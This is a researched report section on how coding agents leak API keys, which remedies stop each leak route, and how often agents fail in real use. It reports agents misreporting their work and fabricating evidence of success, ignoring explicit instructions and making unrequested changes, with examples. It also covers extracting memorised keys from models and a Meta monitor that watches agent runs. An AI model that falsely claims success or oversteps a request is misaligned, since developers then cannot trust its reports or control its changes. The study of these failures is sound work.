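*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looked for real secrets in 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code. A search for typical patterns flagged 1,380 conversations. A classifier removed those whose strings looked like placeholders, leaving 209, which the researchers checked by hand. They found real secrets in 111, and in 84 of those the user had supplied the secret. The 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys, because some users pasted the same key and request repeatedly.

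That is about one conversation in 750, but the count is probably too low. The pattern search can miss unusual formats, and the researchers don't describe checking the conversations the classifier discarded. The secrets in the other 27 conversations aren't necessarily keys that the model produced by itself, because the researchers counted a secret as the user's only if it closely matched the user's text.

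The conversations took place in a chat window between April 2023 and May 2024, so ChatGPT received a key only if a user pasted it. A coding agent can find keys by itself, so the rate for agents could be higher, but the study doesn't measure it.

### Keys that models have memorised

*Memorisation* is the reproduction of specific passages from the training data. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) explains that public code includes credentials that developers published by mistake, and that a model trained on that code may repeat them. A model is more likely to repeat a credential that appears many times in its training data, such as a key that someone copied into 50 projects.

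Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, report recovering real keys from three commercial systems, including Claude Code and at least one from OpenAI. The problem therefore isn't limited to small open models. But they were looking for keys, so their result doesn't show how often one appears in response to an ordinary coding request.

Most key-like strings that a model writes are not real keys. A provider generates its keys at random but gives them a fixed format, such as a standard prefix followed by a certain number of letters and digits. A model can learn the format, but unless it has memorised the key, it can only guess the random part, as with a stranger's birthday. With 32 random characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, there are

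$$62^{32}\approx 2.3\times 10^{57}$$

possible keys. Even if a billion of them were in use, the chance that a randomly invented key would match one is less than one in $10^{48}$. A real key in a model's output must therefore have come from the prompt or the training data.

Other key-like strings are placeholders for the developer to replace, such as `your-api-key-here`. These placeholders were common in the conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched.

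Memorisation mostly endangers the key's owner, who may have no connection with the person using the agent. If the key came from a public repository, it was already exposed, and the model gives strangers another way to find it. When GitGuardian retested the valid secrets it had found in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. Several generations of models could have trained on them in that time.

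### Which remedy closes which route

The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | Committed keys | Keys in prompts and logs | Memorised keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan before each commit | Stops keys that the scanner recognises | No effect | Keeps new keys out of public training data |
| Deny access to secret files | Helps, since the agent can't copy a key it hasn't read | Blocks some ways of reading the files, but not pasted keys | No effect |
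| Keep keys in a separate service | The agent has no key to commit | The agent has no key to reveal, but can still misuse its access | No effect |
| Use short-lived keys | Limits how long a leaked key works | Limits how long a leaked key works | The key has probably expired before the model's release |
| Revoke the key | Makes every copy useless | Makes every copy useless | Makes every copy useless |

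### Scanning, denying access and hiding values

A secret scanner looks for known key formats and for strings that seem random. It is much better to run it before a commit than afterwards, because a blocked commit never enters the history. But a pre-commit scan can't catch a key in output that nobody commits, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also points out. Scanners can also miss keys in unfamiliar places. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), existing tools often overlooked the keys in Claude Code's settings because they were inside saved shell commands. Developers can prevent that leak by listing `.claude/` in both `.npmignore` and `.gitignore`.

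Secret scanners can also raise false alarms. The classifier from *WildCode Revisited* was right 99.7% of the time on artificial examples, but only 111 of the 209 real conversations it flagged contained an actual secret. A developer who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner.

To keep keys out of the prompt, a developer can forbid the agent to open certain files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), such a rule in Claude Code blocks the built-in file tools and recognised commands such as `cat`. The rule doesn't block a search through the whole folder or a script that opens the file itself, unless the developer also turns on the sandbox, which restricts every command the agent runs. A written instruction not to read secrets is weaker still, because nothing enforces it.

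Software can also replace keys in tool output before the harness sends it to the provider, but replacing them with a generic label can prevent the agent from completing its tasks. In tests by Xia and Park, four models completed 93.5% to 100% of 200 tasks with the original text, but only 2.5% when generic labels replaced keys, file paths and other private details. One reason is that a model may see `API_KEY` and conclude that the key is missing.

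SlotGuard, a research tool, replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format and restores the real one on the developer's machine when a command needs it. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. In a separate test, none of 852 planted credentials reached the provider, whereas the best alternative leaked 23.5%. The researchers who built SlotGuard also made up the test data and planted the credentials, and they acknowledge that the tool can miss secrets. SlotGuard will probably do somewhat worse on real projects.

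### Keeping the key away from the agent

A more thorough solution is to keep the key in a separate service, often called a vault or broker. The agent asks the service to send a request, for example to GitHub, and the service adds the key where the agent can't see it. The safe version of the "summarise" button works in much the same way, except that the browser asks for the request instead of an agent.

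*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of a service of this kind. The researchers searched for the key from inside the environment where the agent's code runs, looking in environment variables, common file locations and the outgoing request. They also sent requests to three sites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the service would attach the key to a request for the wrong recipient. All 16 checks had the expected security outcome, and an authorised request to GitHub worked.

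A second connection, to an economic data provider, failed because the service put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the connection didn't work until someone corrected the settings. The researchers work for Corvic, the company that makes the service, and they describe the study as small and not a certification. They didn't test redirected requests or an attack on one of the approved destinations.

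A vault protects the key but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the key allows deletion, an agent that misunderstands a request can still delete things. Kenney and colleagues rated eight risks from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, but the reasoning is sound. For the "summarise" button, the agent could use a test key with a low spending limit and no access to the live account.

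### Short-lived keys and revocation

A key that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it a week later. Some systems also tie an access token to a second key that never leaves the developer's device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Ganesan proposes a complete design of this kind for agents but hasn't yet built a full version. Adoption is also slow. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that supports limited and expiring access. Even with short-lived keys, the system needs one long-lived credential to request new ones, and the agent shouldn't be able to read it.

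Once a key has leaked, the only reliable remedy is to revoke it. Deleting the line from the code isn't enough, because version control keeps every earlier commit. If one commit adds the key and the next removes it, anyone with the repository can still open the first. This command lists the commits on every branch that added or removed the key, without printing the key itself:

```
git log --all --oneline -S"$TEXT_API_KEY"
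```

Rewriting the Git history can remove the key from the developer's copy, but not from copies other people have made. Chen and colleagues reported credentials in 107 skills, and the owners removed most of them, but copies survived in more than 50 forks. Published npm packages are just as hard to recall. Lakera advises treating any credential in one as compromised from the moment of publication.

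Many owners put off revoking an old key because it may still be in use in places they have forgotten, which would stop working. If only the "summarise" button uses the key, replacing it takes a few minutes. The developer creates a new key, gives it to the server, checks that the button works and then revokes the old key. If strangers are already running up charges, the developer should revoke the old key first, even though the button will be down for a while.

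## How often the failures occur and how one leads to another

Studies of real sessions show which failures developers run into most, and studies of complete runs show which failures tend to come first. Neither kind of study was designed around hallucination, repetition, leaked secrets and compliance with leading questions, so these four failures only partly fit the published categories.

### What developers object to

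*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, from May 2026, is the largest study of real use, covering 20,574 sessions in 1,639 software projects. Developers saved 14,789 of the sessions with the tool SpecStory and published them with their code between September 2024 and April 2026. Most of these took place in a code editor. The other 5,785 sessions took place in a terminal and come from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues used.

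The study looks for misalignment, meaning a breakdown that shows when the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half because the quoted evidence didn't support the claim, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode, and in a sample of 100, 84% of its labels for the type of breakdown were right.

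| Type of breakdown | All episodes | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreports its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
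| Runs a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some episodes have several labels. In one example of misreporting, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place, but the first attempt to use the feature failed because the database lacked a column.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. The conversation shows a resolution in 9.33% of them, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. That figure is low partly because an error that an agent fixes before anyone objects doesn't count as an episode.

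From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even as false reports become less frequent. For example, if 1,000 messages once produced 100 episodes, 20 of them false reports, and now produce 60, 15 of them false reports, the share has risen from 20% to 25% while the number has fallen. Terminal sessions, which have more misreporting, are also concentrated late in the period. The share rose within both editor sessions and terminal sessions, but neither rise was statistically significant. The evidence that agents increasingly misreport their work is therefore weak.

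The study's main limitation is that it includes only failures that a developer objected to. It misses bugs that developers fix without complaint and false reports that they believe. Developers readily complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction, which may be one reason that category is the largest. Yang and colleagues' 37.24% rate of unfaithful reports doesn't have this problem, because it comes from randomly chosen sessions.

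### When a failed run goes wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with automatic tests. They combined seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. Of 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. For each failed run, the researchers marked three points:

- The *decisive error* is the one that determines the eventual failure. It needn't be the first error in the run. The median was step 7.
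- *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never recovers. The median was step 12.
- The *first visible sign* is the first output that exposes the error. The median was about step 16, in a failed run with a median length of 27 steps.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, even though the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. Subtracting those two medians doesn't necessarily give the median gap, and the gaps were very uneven. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

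In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder for the site. It wrote every page there and hit no problem until step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

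Acting on an unchecked assumption, as in this run, was the most common cause of a decisive error (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%). Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent already had or could have checked, and 32.8% to lack of knowledge or ability.

After lock-in, most agents kept working. The table shows what took up most of the remaining steps.

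| Main behaviour after lock-in | Failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it. The timing is consistent with this, but annotators judge lock-in in hindsight and may well place it at the moment when the agent stops trying and makes something up.

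Errors were also common in successful runs, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of them. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

Failures are much harder to detect early in a run than afterwards. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run, it detected at most 28.8% of the runs that had already locked in, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

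### Whether hindsight finds the right step

An experiment from October 2026 gives a reason to treat labels like these with caution. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents many times from intermediate points of their own failed runs. If $h_t$ is the history after step $t$, the share of restarts that succeed estimates

$$V(h_t)=P(\text{success}\mid h_t)$$

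The drop at step $t$ is $V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$. In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's original chance of solving the task. If the original chance was 0.6 and one step lowered the chance from 0.5 to 0.1, that step accounts for two thirds of the loss.

The team asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. The agent's chance of success didn't drop at 107 (66%) of the 162 steps they marked. A person with a software background did somewhat better, but five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels also showed no drop. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

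This doesn't refute the results of Zhao and colleagues, who looked for the decisive error rather than the first mistake and used different agents and tasks. Their two annotators agreed closely, but both reviewed the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have increased their agreement, and they could both have picked the wrong step. The medians of 7 and 12 are a good guide to when a reader can see, in hindsight, that a run had gone wrong, but weaker evidence of when the agent's chance of success dropped sharply. Measuring that drop directly takes many restarts, an average of 331 for each failed run in Shen and colleagues' study.

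### What successful agents do differently

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across all tasks, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for the failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

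They also found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run on checks (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

The strength of the model can explain these differences, but task difficulty can't, because the agents faced the same tasks. A better model may both read more before editing and write better fixes, so forcing a weak model to read first might help less than the correlations imply. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checks. The habits are still useful warning signs, particularly early editing, which a harness can detect within ten steps.

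### Misbehaviour and recovery at Meta

Benchmarks and published sessions leave out most work inside companies. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents misbehaved when engineers at Meta used them. Language models classified about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use and flagged 29.2% of them. The agent didn't follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14.02%, made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%, and got stuck in a loop in 5.21%. Some runs had several problems. The team required at least 80% of the classifiers' flags to be correct, but didn't report how many problems the classifiers missed.

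Meta built a system called Wink in response. A second model reads the run at regular intervals, and if it detects one of these problems, the harness adds advice to the agent's prompt. Another model then judged whether the agent had recovered, meaning that the same problem didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.93% of the runs with a single intervention and 79.07% of those with several.

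These rates make the system look more effective than it probably is. Recovery doesn't mean the agent finished the task correctly. Some agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues noticed cases where the advice arrived after the agent had already recovered. An agent that doesn't recover is also more likely to receive a second intervention, which moves it out of the single-intervention group and raises that group's recovery rate.

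The comparisons with a control group are more reliable, and they show modest gains. In one, the detector found misbehaviour in 15.14% of its checks when the harness passed on the advice and 18.61% when it didn't. In a separate 15-day trial with half of the traffic, the system reduced interventions by engineers by 4.2% per session and token use by 5.3%.

### Where the four failures fit

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 apps with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, but did not report how common each pattern was. The table matches the failure modes in this report to the closest category in each study.

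| Failure | *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Zhao and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | DAPLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, functions or inputs | Hidden within faulty code | Hidden within missing knowledge and false assumptions | Partly, as calls to tools that don't exist | Partly, as invented settings and keys |
| False reports | 22.58% of episodes | 26% of failed runs | None | None, though hidden errors are similar |
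| Repeated actions | None | Main behaviour after lock-in in 15% of failed runs | 5.21% of runs | None |
| Following a mistaken suggestion | None | None | None | None |
| Exposed secrets | None | None | None | Included, with no rate |

The data cover false reports best, followed by repetition. Invented names occur in these runs, but the categories are too broad to show how often.

Users' mistaken suggestions are missing from the table, but that is not evidence that such errors are rare. Terminal-Bench has no user to make them. In real sessions, a developer who wrongly believes that the API is down has no reason to object when the agent adds retries. Meta's classifiers check for departures from the request, so an agent that faithfully carries out a wrong diagnosis would pass.

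Leaked secrets rarely appear in failure studies because a leaked key doesn't make a test fail. A benchmark counts the run as a success, so a study of failed runs never examines it. In a real session, the feature works and the developer sees nothing to complain about. DAPLab found exposed keys because its researchers deliberately tested the security of the finished apps.

Many failures belong to none of the four kinds. About 77% of the episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* don't involve misreporting, and most of its largest categories concern instructions that the agent ignored or misunderstood. None of the studies gives a single figure for ordinary logic errors. The closest are the 17.82% of episodes with faulty code and the 32.8% of decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues attribute to lack of knowledge or ability. Both figures probably include some invented functions, and both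 leave out logic errors that were put in other categories.

Mehtiyev and Assunção describe twelve tasks that none of 19 agents solved, although each needed changes to no more than ten lines in one file. The best agent on each task found the right file, but in ten of the twelve it failed because it misjudged where or how broadly to make the fix. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution screen. The correct fix was three lines in the saving code, but the agent rewrote four files that control the display. Checking package names, blocking loops or requiring an honest report wouldn't have solved this task.

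### From a false assumption to a false report

None of these studies documents a complete chain from an early false assumption through repeated failed repairs to a false final message. The closest example is a Gemini run in *Failure as a Process*. The agent had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` with certain access rules. Its first command used `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and returned the error `sudo: not found`. The error meant that `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

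Its second command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which failed with the same message. The part after `&&` runs only if the part before it succeeds, so the message implies that the agent had just created the directory it needed. But the agent decided that it couldn't create the directory, tried again under `/tmp`, and got the same error twice more. It then built the directory in its home folder, wrote that the shared directory was set up, and checked the access rules there. The rules were right, but the directory was in the wrong place. The published account stops at this check, so it doesn't include the agent's closing message.

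Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an unchecked assumption led directly to a false report, with no series of failed repairs in between. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and assured the user that they would now exist, but the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server. The agent's code split the setup commands into pieces and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did.

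The totals are also consistent with such a chain, but they don't prove it. Zhao and colleagues found another unproductive behaviour, such as repairing the wrong problem, in 41% of the runs with fabricated success. Runs with both made up about 11% of all failed runs, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of these began with a false assumption. In the developer sessions, faulty code and misreporting occurred together 1.2 times as often as they would by chance.

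The full chain of failures in the "summarise" button example is therefore a hypothesis. The agent might accept the developer's false claim that the API is down, add retries, rerun the same failing test several times, lose the record of those failures when the harness compresses the history, and report that the button works. Some evidence supports most of these steps individually. To test the whole chain, researchers could restart failed runs from just before the agent accepts the false claim, give it the correct fact in half of them, and compare how many runs in each half end in a false report.

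### Why the rates can't be ranked

The percentages can't be ranked against each other, for the reasons shown in the table. They don't establish, for example, that false reports are ten times as common as leaked keys.

| Rate | What the researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.63–5.02% | Mentions of invented packages | All package mentions by five models |
| 37.24% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports |
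| 22.58% | Episodes of misreporting | Episodes a developer objected to |
| 26% | Runs with fabricated success | Failed runs |
| 29.0% | Runs with at least one exact repeat | All runs with full history in Chen and colleagues' main test |
| 5.21% | Runs stuck in a loop | Runs in daily use at Meta |
| 3.2% | Leaked secrets, apparently | Commits made with Claude Code |

The same events can produce different percentages depending on what they are counted against. Misreporting occurred in 22.58% of episodes, which is about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions. If some sessions had more than one, the share of sessions affected must be lower than 18%. Fabricated success occurred in 26% of failed runs, or about 308 runs, which is 17% of all the runs Zhao and colleagues analysed if no successful run contained any.

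Error rates also rise with the size of the unit measured. A report with 20 claims is more likely to contain a false one than a report with two, even if each claim is equally reliable. Definitions of a loop also differ, which helps explain why one loop rate is more than five times the other. Chen and colleagues counted any run in which a single call returned the same result twice, whereas Meta's classifiers flagged agents that were making little or no progress. None of the rates measures harm, and one leaked payment key can do far more damage than a hundred repeated searches.

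Comparisons within one study are safer, because the unit and the definition stay the same. At Meta, failures to follow instructions fell from 18.69% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.19% with Claude Opus 4.5, while loops rose from 2.18% to 3.59%. This comparison could still be misleading if engineers gave the two models different work.
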